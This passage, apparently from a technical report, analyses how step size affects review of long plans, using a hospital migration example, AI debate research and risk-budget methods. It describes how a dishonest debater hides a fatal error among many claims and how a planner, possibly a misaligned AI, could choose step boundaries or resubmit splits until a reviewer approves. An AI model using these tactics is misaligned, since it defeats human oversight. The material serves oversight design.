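| Grows in proportion to size | 0.03 | Over 99.9% | 36 | Over 99.9% |

The whole-plan review has a signal of 6 in every row. It is no better than adding scores from small steps when noise grows with the square root of size, and it is worse when noise grows faster. But separate verdicts still miss 44 percent of flaws at the square-root rate, so a reviewer can have all the necessary evidence in the small steps and still not use it.

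Where a real reviewer falls in this table depends on the flaw. Counting five minutes of outage involves almost no noise, so adding up 60 small numbers will be more accurate than estimating the total from the whole plan. A small shift of purpose is much harder to quantify. A reviewer may be about as unsure whether one paragraph has drifted from the original aim as whether the whole plan has, and in that case reviewing the whole plan works much better.

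Adding scores also averages out only independent errors. If the errors on any two of the 36 steps have a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the total rises from 6 to 12.7, and the signal-to-noise ratio in the original example falls from 1 to 0.47. If a reviewer trusts every step slightly too much, judging more steps will not make them more accurate.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether material has gone missing. They measure the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the measured stock at the end. Extra inventories divide the year into shorter periods. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) considered a thief who takes a fixed total and divides it among the periods in the way that is hardest to detect. For a given rate of false alarms,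 the test with the best guaranteed chance of detection ignores the intermediate inventories and checks only the overall balance. The thief gains nothing by spreading the theft, because this test depends only on the total. Errors in the intermediate inventories don't affect it either, because each of those measurements ends one period and starts the next, so the errors cancel.

The drawback is that inspectors must wait until the end of the year. Avenhaus and colleagues compared several tests that can raise an alarm sooner, including some based on running sums, and found that none was best in all circumstances. The hospital avoids this problem if it reviews the whole plan before any work starts, because the reviewer can add up all 240 actions immediately. If the hospital instead reviews each step just before running it, and learns the length of each outage only afterwards, it faces the same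 problem as the inspectors.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Sometimes a plan has one serious error but nobody can tell where it is, and every step looks slightly doubtful while none looks wrong. Researchers have studied this problem most in *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they continue until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check. Researchers hoped this would let people supervise arguments far too long to read.

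Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people in both roles and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. One example uses a large product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows this must be false for at least one range, but would have to factor the number to say which.

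A debater can also hide a flaw in ordinary logic by splitting an argument into many claims. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and argues for both "A" and "A implies F." Exactly one of these is false. Splitting each of them in a similar way gives four claims, one of which is false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding it.

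Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they studied, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They found that honest arguments can look much the same. A correct argument may be long and depend on every step, and an honest debater who doesn't know of any error can say only that each step is very probably right. In their examples, judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a small claim to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to require that much confidence.

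Asking both debaters to write out their entire arguments and checking every line works only if the arguments are short enough to check. For longer ones, Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument would have to be fairly short, or robust enough to be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. If the conclusion could be false only when at least a quarter of the 1,024 claims were false, 20 random checks of an argument with a false conclusion would find a false claim more than 99 percent of the time.

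The hospital's reviewers can read all 240 actions, so they won't miss a wrong dose just because the plan is long. But showing that a single action is correct may take a much longer argument. The claim that action 98 converts every drug code correctly might depend on tens of thousands of conversions. If the totals don't match, a reviewer might know that some conversions are wrong without knowing which.

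### Estimating doubt instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. One AI system, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The critic, a second AI system called the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. The prover earns a reward when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and larger errors earn more.

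Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate will be off by 0.01. A prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose error it cannot find.

This is a problem for honest provers, because an estimator can also express a little doubt about every part of a correct argument. The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if the prover's argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when the answer to each subclaim changes at random with probability at most ε, however those changes are correlated. When ρ is small, small doubts about the parts cannot produce a large doubt about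 the whole.

For example, suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two thirds of them support it. Overturning the majority requires changing at least a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. If a plan has two backups and needs only one, both must fail, so ρ = 1. But if a plan is sound only when all n of its steps are sound, one bad step is enough to make it unsound, so ρ = n. For the hospital's three ways of splitting its plan, ρ is 15, 40 or 240.

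If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat false claims on average, but it will also defeat some true ones. A hospital using this method would err towards rejecting sound plans. The guarantee also allows the estimator's computation to grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, so the method suits splitting a plan into a few parts at a time. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

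Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one. If the original claim is false, the critic reaches a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, or 1/ρ^d after d rounds. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. They also proved that no method that can only ask a person for verdicts can work reliably with far fewer than ρ^d questions.

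Changing the step size does not make a random check more likely to find a single wrong action. If all 240 actions in a plan must be right and one is wrong, checking one action at random finds it with probability 1/240. Splitting the plan into 15 stages, picking one at random, and then checking one of its 16 actions gives 1/15 × 1/16, which is also 1/240. A plan that can survive some mistakes, such as one with a second backup, does help, as does having enough time to check everything.

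Recent experiments with debate do not settle how much obfuscated arguments matter in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a narrower question, whether debate helps weaker models judge answers in areas where correctness can be verified. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves tasks without automatic evaluation, where people most need help, to future work.

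### Who draws the boundaries

In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater chooses how to split the claim. A planner that divides its own plan into steps has similar influence, because it decides which actions the reviewer sees together. It could use this influence without changing any action or describing any of them falsely.

The 240 actions can be cut, in order, into 40 steps of varying size in about 10^45 ways, and many of these would look sensible. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes the general problem that when many solutions are acceptable, a misaligned AI system may exploit its freedom to choose among them. Describing the steps allows similar freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it and what they decide later.

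A planner can do all of this without intending to. If its developers reward it for plans that reviewers approve, it may learn to split plans in ways that win approval, whether or not the plans are sound. Resubmission can have the same effect. Suppose a reviewer rejects a flawed plan 80 percent of the time, independently for each new split. If the planner can try ten splits, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will pass. The hospital should therefore keep earlier objections on file and require an answer to them, even if the planner has since moved the boundaries.

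It is safer for someone other than the planner to decide where steps begin and end, or for the hospital to fix a rule before the planner starts. The rule can be partly random. With six-action steps, for example, the hospital could roll a die to place the first boundary after the planner has submitted the plan. Any two neighboring actions would then fall in different steps only one time in six, so the planner could not arrange to separate them. Reviewers should also be able to reject a split without finding a flaw, as the critic can in Li and colleagues' protocol.

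Random boundaries do nothing about the outage, which is too small in every step wherever the boundaries fall.

### Running totals and a review of the whole

The simplest remedy for the outage is a *running total*. Each step receives the number of minutes used so far, adds its own and passes the result to the next step, so the total becomes one more condition at the interface. The first 48 outages use up the hospital's 240 minutes, so the reviewer rejects the 49th, although it is no longer than the others.

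The same method works for risks. The chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even when they are correlated. If the hospital accepts a total risk of 5 percent, its 240 actions can have an average risk of about 0.02 percent each. Just 50 actions with a risk of 0.1 percent each would use up the whole 5 percent.

Several proposed systems keep such totals. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), each action with side effects has a price based on a cautious estimate of its risk. The action runs only if the price fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise, the system substitutes a safer action, escalates the decision or records a failure. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models, and continually estimates how much each has used. *RATION* (2026) limits the measurable risks that an agent accumulates during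 a task, and reports substantially better security with little loss of usefulness.

If every risk estimate is half what it should be, the running total will be too. The hospital also has to know in advance what to count. Someone who tracks minutes of outage will not notice that the plan gives a few more people access to the records at each stage, unless access has its own total. Changes of purpose are even harder to count, but reviewers can compare each version with the original aim instead of the previous version. In the earlier example, they would see coverage fall from 97 to 94 to 91 percent, and could stop well before it reached 69.

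A separate review of the whole plan can catch problems in totals that nobody thought to track. The reviewer should ask whether the approved steps together achieve the original aim at an acceptable cost. Repeating the step reviews on a larger scale is less useful, since people miss many local flaws in long pieces of work. Barnes and Christiano added a similar question to their debates after finding that dishonest debaters could make a series of correct claims with a misleading overall implication. The question let the honest debater challenge the implication without pretending that one of the claims was false.

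Evaluations of AI agents increasingly assess both individual steps and whole runs. *HINTBench* (2026) has a checker judge whether a whole run was unsafe and mark any risky steps, in cases where nobody is attacking the agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting violations at both levels, because a system can look safe on average and still produce rare, catastrophic chains of events.

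A checker can also account for later steps before they happen by forecasting them. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast where an agent's run is heading and to use the forecast when judging the run's safety. Across four benchmarks, this improved protection by an average of 15.9 percentage points over other guard models and let agents complete 5.1 points more of their harmless tasks. Forecasting may not explain all of the gain, because the guard models could differ in other ways, but the higher completion rate suggests that the model was not just rejecting more.

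The hospital would have to find time to review the whole plan. Reading all 9,600 words at 200 words a minute takes 48 minutes. That would leave 48 seconds of the four-hour review for each action, instead of a minute.

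## Whether a best step size exists and how to estimate it

Flaws are harder to spot in large steps because each contains many actions, while small steps require more verdicts and leave more dependencies that cross step boundaries. Whether an intermediate size is best depends on how fast each of these problems grows, and a single formula can compare them. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

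### One formula for undetected flaws

U(s) = L(f/s + a·s^(β−1) + q·t·s^(r−1))

The expected number of undetected flaws, U(s), is the sum of those missed because of the number of verdicts, the contents of the steps, and the interfaces between the steps.

The plan needs L/s verdicts, and each adds f undetected flaws on average, however small the step is. This rate is separate from the earlier lapse rate ℓ. A reviewer who randomly overlooks 5 percent of visible flaws does so at every step size, which raises U by the same amount everywhere. The rate f covers only the extra misses that come from giving many verdicts, for example through habit, lost context or the rarity of flaws.

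A step of s actions also lets through an average of a·s^β flaws because it contains so much to check, where a is the average for a single action and β describes how fast the average grows with step size. If β = 1, doubling the step size doubles the number of missed flaws, so the reviewer misses the same share at every size. If β = 2, doubling the step size quadruples the number. This would make sense if the reviewer's difficulty came mainly from comparing pairs of actions, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the step size.

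Finally, by Rent's rule, a step has t·s^r connection ends at its boundary, and each has a chance q of an error the reviewer misses. Multiplying these amounts by the number of steps, L/s, gives the formula.

The table uses L = 240, f = 0.001, a = 0.0001, β = 2, q = 0.0005, t = 4 and r = 1/2.

| Actions per step (s) | Steps (n) | From the number of verdicts | From inside the steps | From the interfaces | Total, U(s) |
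|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.00 | 5.76 | 0.03 | 5.8 |

U is lowest near six actions per step, and every size from four to ten gives a U within 10 percent of that minimum. A hospital that picks any size in this range therefore loses little, but splitting the plan into single actions nearly doubles the number of undetected flaws.

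The figure for the whole plan is not believable. Suppose the plan has an average of three flaws inside its steps. With the chosen value of a, step size makes the reviewer miss 4.8 percent of them at s = 6 and 12.8 percent at s = 16, close to the values in the earlier curve of misses. But at s = 240 the same rule gives 192 percent, which is impossible. A power law like this one can describe only a limited range of sizes. If the reviewer instead missed 60 percent, the earlier figure, a review of the whole plan would miss 1.8 of the three flaws, still almost five times the total for steps of six.

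This plan isn't safe even at the best step size, where a U of 0.38 supports an assurance of only 62 percent. Halving the reviewer's error rates would halve U at every step size, far more than changing the size between four and ten actions could reduce it.

### When the best size is in the middle

At the lowest point of the curve, making the steps slightly larger adds as many misses inside them as it removes elsewhere. Setting the slope of U(s) to zero gives

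a(β − 1)s^β = f + q·t(1 − r)s^r.

The left side is the harm from slightly larger steps, and the right side is the benefit of fewer verdicts and fewer connection ends. If β is above 1 and r is at most 1, the left side grows faster, so the two sides are equal at exactly one size. With the numbers above, the equation becomes s² = 10 + 10√s, which gives s ≈ 5.9. The best size is a single action or the whole plan only if the solution falls below one action or above the length of the plan.

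If f and q are both zero, extra verdicts and interfaces do no harm. Only the misses inside steps remain, and these increase with step size when β is above 1, so single actions are best. In the example, single actions would already beat pairs if f and q were each one-eleventh as large.

If β = 1, the neutrality result applies to misses inside steps, so their total is the same however the hospital cuts the plan. Everything else in the formula favors larger steps, so one verdict on the whole plan is best. A middle size is therefore best only if reviewers get worse at long steps and each verdict or interface adds some penalty.

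The plan's length, L, doesn't appear in the equation, so a plan twice as long should have twice as many steps of the same size, provided the reviewer also gets twice as much time.

Errors in the estimates have a fairly small effect on the number of undetected flaws. If the true value of a is twice the hospital's estimate, the best size is about four instead of six, but staying at six leaves only 6 or 7 percent more undetected flaws than four would.

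The Rent exponent also has a modest effect on the best size, which falls from five or six for a simple chain (r = 0) to three for a completely tangled plan (r = 1). But the lowest possible U rises from 0.26 to 0.63 over the same range, so the planner would do more good by untangling the plan than the reviewer would by finding the best step size.

### A fixed amount of review time

The formula assumes that the reviewer works equally carefully at every size, but a fixed review time makes that difficult with small steps. If picking up the context takes c minutes per step and the whole review takes T minutes, the share of time left for checking is

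1 − cL/(sT).

Suppose misses inside steps and at interfaces increase in proportion as the share of review time left for checking falls. This assumption is crude, but programmers who reviewed the text editor did find more flaws when they spent longer. If picking up the context takes 20 seconds per step in a four-hour review, U rises from 0.74 to 1.0 for single actions but only from 0.38 to 0.40 for steps of six actions, and the best size hardly changes. If it takes a full minute, single actions leave no time for checking, and the best size is about seven.

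With a time limit, the length of the plan also matters. If the plan grows to 480 actions and the reviewer still has four hours, context takes up twice as much of the review at the same step size.

### Flaws outside the formula

The formula leaves out the hospital's five-hour outage and any wrong dose the reviewer doesn't know is wrong. Flaws like these add about the same amount to U at every size. They don't move the minimum, but they lower the assurance, so a hospital could find the best size and still be far too confident in the plan.

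The formula also leaves out false alarms, gives a fatal dose the same weight as a harmless mistake, and assumes that all cuts of the same size are equally good. A planner that chooses where to cut could easily make the last assumption false.

### How many parts to split an estimate into

Decision analysts faced a similar problem when asking people to estimate probabilities. A person can estimate the chance of an event directly, or split the question into easier ones and calculate the answer from those. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived the random error of the calculated answer in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. Cho (1992) sets out their model in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*.

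Let A be the event of interest, such as the migration running late. Let B₁ to Bₙ be background events of which exactly one will happen, such as different numbers of technicians coming to work. Then

Pr(A) = Σᵢ Pr(A|Bᵢ)·Pr(Bᵢ),

where Pr(A|Bᵢ) is the probability of A if Bᵢ happens. Each estimate on the right is a true value plus a random error. Write wᵢ for the true Pr(Bᵢ) and pᵢ for the true Pr(A|Bᵢ). Let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance of the errors in Pr(Bᵢ) and Pr(Bⱼ), which measures how far they vary together, and let Dᵢⱼ be the same for the errors in Pr(A|Bᵢ) and Pr(A|Bⱼ). If the errors in the Pr(B) estimates are unrelated to those in the Pr(A|B) estimates, the variance of the calculated Pr(A) is

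Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢpⱼCᵢⱼ + wᵢwⱼDᵢⱼ + CᵢⱼDᵢⱼ).

Cho says that Ravinder and his coauthors concluded that splitting can reduce error considerably, especially when people can judge the parts more precisely than the whole, but that adding more parts helps only up to a point.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a direct estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Someone splits the question into n equally likely background events Bᵢ. The true value of each Pr(A|Bᵢ) is 30 percent, and each estimate of it also has a standard error of 10 points. All errors are independent. The table compares two assumptions about the errors in the estimates of Pr(Bᵢ).

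| Background events (n) | Error in Pr(A) if each Pr(Bᵢ) is off by 2 points | Error in Pr(A) if each Pr(Bᵢ) is off by 16% of its value |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct estimate) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

With a fixed error of two percentage points, 16 events are about right and 256 are no better than a direct estimate. But with 64 events, each has a probability of only 1.6 percent, so the error is larger than the probability itself. If the errors shrink along with the probabilities, more events are always better and there is no best number.

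Andradóttir and Bier objected to this kind of fixed assumption in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997). They studied a slightly more general problem, in which the unknown can be any quantity X and the estimate is Σᵢ E(X|Bᵢ)·Pr(Bᵢ), where E(X|Bᵢ) is the average of X if Bᵢ happens. Earlier analyses had assumed that the precision of the parts and the informativeness of the split stay constant as the number of events grows, which Andradóttir and Bier called unreasonable and, for some of these quantities, mathematically impossible. When they let these quantities change, they found cases in which splitting is never worthwhile, cases in which it is worthwhile only near a best number of events, and cases, which nobody had noticed before, in which it is always worthwhile.

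In the example, splitting never helps if all the Pr(A|Bᵢ) estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Averaging them then removes none of the error, which stays at 10 points or more however many events there are.

The choice of events matters as well as their number. Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modelled how the choice affects the averages and the remaining uncertainty within each event. When people can estimate the events' probabilities fairly precisely, the results resemble the rules for stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups of similar members. This is similar to the advice to cut a plan where few dependencies cross. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, warn that a poor choice of split can cause significant inaccuracies.

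This theory does not predict the best step size for a plan, because errors in plan review don't cancel. When someone averages estimates, one that is too high can offset one that is too low, but a false alarm about the allergy list doesn't make up for a missed dosing error. Andradóttir and Bier's objection does apply to plan review. A model that holds f, a and q fixed can produce a minimum that would disappear if the model used the hospital's own measurements of how reviewers' errors change with step size.

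### What happened when people split their estimates

Experiments support splitting in some conditions. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. When they estimated the probabilities through a related event, their answers were more accurate and more consistent on a repeat of the questionnaire.

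Cho tested four levels of splitting, which is more useful for finding the shape of a curve. People rated six imaginary job offers, either as a whole or on up to 12 attributes, and rated them again two weeks later. The average difference between their two ratings of a job fell as the number of attributes rose, but by less and less. The correlation between the two sets of ratings did not improve significantly, so finer splitting may not have made people more consistent about which job they preferred. Ravinder's *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility* reports a related experiment, which found less random error with splitting but no significant difference between three attributes and five.

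These two experiments measured consistency and not accuracy. A reviewer who always approves the wrong opioid setting is perfectly consistent.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of smaller parts. The true values were known, so accuracy could be measured. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, the typical direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 93 and the typical split estimate by a factor of 1.9. But for the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, splitting raised the typical error from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. Splitting generally helped with very large, uncertain numbers and often made estimates of smaller ones worse.

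MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for the large numbers as about 20-fold. That figure is the median difference between the two error factors. Dividing one by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial.

They also suggest that splitting failed with the immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so two parts that are each 20 percent too high give an answer that is 44 percent too high. Splitting a plan could fail for the same reason if action 104 is no easier to judge alone than as part of the medication stage.

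Splitting a task leaves some biases in place and can introduce others. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports that programming students were far too confident about how long their projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in ranges that the students had given about a 1 percent chance, and estimating each subtask separately didn't help.

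The way someone lists the possibilities also affects the answers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes how people tend to spread probability evenly over the events they are given. Suppose a reviewer is equally suspicious of all 15 stages in the hospital's plan, so the medication stage gets 7 percent of the suspicion. If the planner splits that stage into three and leaves the others alone, the three parts together get 18 percent, although the plan hasn't changed. Splitting could therefore direct attention to a dangerous stage or away from one.

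### The module size with the fewest faults

Software engineers once thought they had found a best size for pieces of a program. In 1997, Les Hatton argued that medium-sized modules, of 200 to 400 lines in any programming language, have the fewest faults per line. He explained this by limited short-term memory, as in the earlier explanation for large review steps, and took that memory to hold about seven items.

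Pipitone (2009) summarizes Hatton's model in a review of the article. The number of faults grows with the logarithm of module size up to the memory limit and with the square of size beyond it, so faults per unit of size fall and then rise as modules get larger. Hatton thought that very small modules did worse because programmers don't rehearse a module's interfaces in memory as they do its contents. Pipitone found this explanation too brief to be convincing. In a later article on object-oriented software, which consists of many small units called classes, Hatton called any approach that divides a system into large numbers of small components fundamentally wrong.

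Other researchers had also reported best sizes, but these ranged from 83 statements in one study to 877 lines in another. *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) lists one study that found that, above 500 lines, size had no relation to faults per line.

In *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (2000; a 2002 journal article has the same title), El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues argued that the curve came from the way faults per line is calculated. It is the number of faults divided by size, so plotting it against size puts size on both axes. Suppose modules have one fault on average, whatever their length. A ten-line module then has 100 faults per thousand lines, while a thousand-line module has one. The small module looks much worse even though it is no more likely to contain a fault.

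El-Emam and colleagues cite a formula by Chayes for the correlation that appears when faults and size are unrelated. If V is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean, the correlation between faults per line and size is approximately

−V(size)/√(V(faults)² + V(size)²).

If faults and size vary equally in this sense, the correlation is −0.71, which most researchers would consider strong.

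They also apply the method to lung cancer, where death rates rise with the number of cigarettes people smoke. Dividing the death rate by the number of packs gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point around three quarters of a pack a day, which wrongly suggests that this is the healthiest amount to smoke. Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* (2023) accepts that the U-shaped plots were an artefact.

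El-Emam and colleagues tested directly for a memory limit in 326 classes from three commercial systems. They compared statistical models in which the chance of a fault starts to rise at some threshold with models in which it rises smoothly from the start. None of the systems showed a threshold, which is good evidence against a sudden limit in software of this kind. A smooth curve can still have a minimum, though, as U(s) does.

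Their criticism doesn't make faults per line useless either. If modules of s lines have F(s) faults on average, a program of 10,000 lines has 10,000·F(s)/s faults, so someone dividing a fixed program would want the module size with the fewest faults per line. For example, if every module had one fault regardless of its length, splitting the program into ten modules instead of a hundred would result in ten faults instead of a hundred. U(s), the number of undetected flaws per step divided by the number of actions per step, has the same form.

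Nobody divided the same program in different ways, which is a serious problem because small and large modules in a real system do different jobs. One explanation for the curve, mentioned by El-Emam and colleagues, is that faults at interfaces are spread evenly among modules. Merging small modules might then remove some of those faults. Another is that programmers test large modules less thoroughly and miss more of their faults, in which case merging would only hide faults. Both explanations produce the same curve, so the curve can't show whether merging small modules would help.

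A hospital could make the same mistake with its review records. If planners put risky actions in small steps, those steps will have more flaws per action, even if small steps are the best way to review those actions.

### Measuring the curve for a real reviewer

The hospital can avoid this problem by planting known flaws in plans that experts have already checked, then splitting the same plans at several step sizes. It should include flaws inside steps, such as a wrong dose, and flaws at interfaces, such as an incomplete directory. Real incidents are a better source than invented mistakes, which may be too easy to spot. Each plan should get only about three flaws, because the hospital needs to measure the effect of flaws being rare.

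Testing three sizes that are far apart, such as 1, 6 and 24 actions, will reveal more than testing three similar ones. The hospital should assign reviewers to sizes at random, give them all the same total time and level of detail, and never show anyone the same plan twice. The main result is the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss. The number of planted flaws, which is the denominator, stays the same at every size, so the arithmetic alone cannot create a curve, although it did for software modules.

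For flaws inside steps, the simplest useful curve is

m(s) = ℓ + b/s + k·s.

Here ℓ is the constant lapse rate, b/s represents the extra misses with small steps, and k·s represents the extra misses with large ones. This formula fixes β at 2 because measurements at three step sizes can't determine four unknowns. Suppose reviewers miss 13.8 percent of these flaws with steps of one action, 11.1 percent with steps of six and 24.5 percent with steps of 24. Solving the three equations gives ℓ ≈ 5 percent, b ≈ 8 percent and k ≈ 0.8 percent.

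To turn these shares into numbers of flaws, the hospital needs to know how many real flaws its planner makes. It can estimate this by having two people check some plans independently. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the second person found two thirds of the first person's flaws. If those 10 flaws are also two thirds of all the flaws, there are 15 in total. This estimate will be too low if both people tend to miss the same flaws.

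If the 15 flaws came from five plans of 240 actions, the planner makes 0.0125 flaws per action. Multiplying this by b and k gives f = 0.001 and a = 0.0001, the values in the worked example. The 5 percent lapse rate adds 0.15 undetected flaws to each plan at every step size, so the lowest U rises to 0.53.

The hospital needs to count interfaces separately. Once it has a dependency graph, software can count the connection ends at each step size, which is more reliable than assuming a value for r. If past plans had errors at one in 200 connection ends, and reviewers miss a tenth of planted interface flaws, then q = 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005.

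To show that steps of 24 are worse than steps of six, with a difference at least twice its standard error, the hospital needs about 60 planted flaws at each size. To show that single actions are worse than steps of six, it needs about 1,200, because the difference is only 2.7 percentage points. At three flaws per plan and four hours per review, that would take 1,600 hours at each size. Automated checkers could do this many reviews, but few hospitals could spare the staff. With human reviewers, it is more realistic to identify the sizes that are clearly too large and accept some uncertainty about the smallest ones.

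The last test uses new plans and a step size left out of the fit. For steps of 12, the fitted curve predicts that reviewers will miss about 15 percent of the flaws inside steps. If they miss 25 percent, either the formula has the wrong shape or the new plans are harder, and the hospital should measure more sizes before relying on the minimum.

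## What experiments with automated checkers found

Measuring the curve for human reviewers could take the hospital thousands of hours. Automated checkers work much faster, so researchers have varied how much a checker judges at once, or how often, in fact-checking, in step-by-step work by AI systems, and in mathematical proofs about programs. None of these checkers reviewed a written plan, and most of the experiments changed something else along with the size of the pieces, but the results still give some idea of when splitting helps.

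### How many facts to check at once

Many fact-checking systems split a claim into parts, compare each part with evidence, and accept the claim only if every part passes. A hospital uses the same rule if it approves a plan only when every step passes, so a part of a claim with several facts is much like a step of a plan with several actions.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim by its *atomicity*:

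atomicity = log₂(number of facts).

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with 16 facts has 4. An atomicity of −1 means the claim is partly trivial. For example, "The String is a collection of poetry" is one fact, and splitting it further produces pieces such as "String exists."

Lu and colleagues took single facts from texts by two AI systems, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims of up to 16 facts. They had three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters check claims of every size. Each model had retrieved passages as evidence, a few worked examples, or neither. They mainly measured the checker's *confidence*, which is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false" (0.8 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1).

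The claim size that checkers judged most confidently varied by model and was not always the smallest. With retrieved passages, confidence was highest on single facts for Llama 3 8B, on pairs of facts for an older Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and on claims with four facts for a small model trained for fact-checking.

Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across the experiment, but a checker can be confident and wrong, so a peak in confidence at two facts doesn't prove that the checker makes the fewest mistakes there.

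The size that makes each verdict most accurate can also be smaller than the size that produces the fewest errors across a whole plan. Suppose a checker is wrong 5 percent of the time about single facts and 6 percent of the time about pairs. Checking 100 facts one at a time takes 100 verdicts and produces five errors on average, while checking them in pairs takes 50 verdicts and produces three. A peak in accuracy at two facts per verdict is therefore slightly stronger evidence against very fine splitting than it looks.

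### A learned rule for when to split

Since no single size suited every checker, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to split. It starts with the whole claim and chooses whether to split it. If it does, a separate language model divides the claim in two and the checker judges both halves. The network then receives a reward:

reward = average confidence in the parts − confidence in the whole.

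If the checker has a confidence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.8 and 0.6 in its halves, the halves average 0.7, so the reward for splitting is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The network then either splits each half or leaves it whole, and continues until it splits no more parts. Over many claims, it learns to stop near the size at which this particular checker is most confident. The training doesn't need labels for which claims are true, which is useful because people have rarely labelled the parts.

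Lu and colleagues compared the rule with four other ways of splitting, on claims with two or four facts. Average confidence rose by 0.07. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on claims from PerplexityAI. They describe the change in accuracy on ChatGPT's claims as negligible and attribute this to those claims being harder. But their published scores, averaged in the same way, show a loss of about 0.11. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, the rule was less accurate than all four alternatives in every condition. With retrieved passages, for instance, it was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 81 to 89 percent for the others.

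One possible reason is that several of the other methods rejected every four-fact claim. These methods were all right exactly 83.5 percent of the time for ChatGPT and 39.2 percent of the time for PerplexityAI. Rejecting every claim would produce these identical scores if those were the percentages of claims that were false. The learned rule probably rejected fewer claims, which helps when most claims are true and hurts when most are false.

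If that is right, the rule mostly replaced false alarms with misses. A hospital that worries more about misses could be worse off, even if its overall accuracy went up. Training on confidence makes the problem hard to notice, because a checker that confidently approves everything gets the same reward as one that confidently judges everything correctly.

### Few parts, many parts and the quality of the split

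Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested several methods on texts ranging from single sentences to long chatbot answers. They report F1 scores averaged over true and false claims. For false claims, F1 combines the share of "false" verdicts that are correct with the share of false claims that the checker finds. F1 for true claims is calculated the same way.

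| Splitting method | Average parts per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule of Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |
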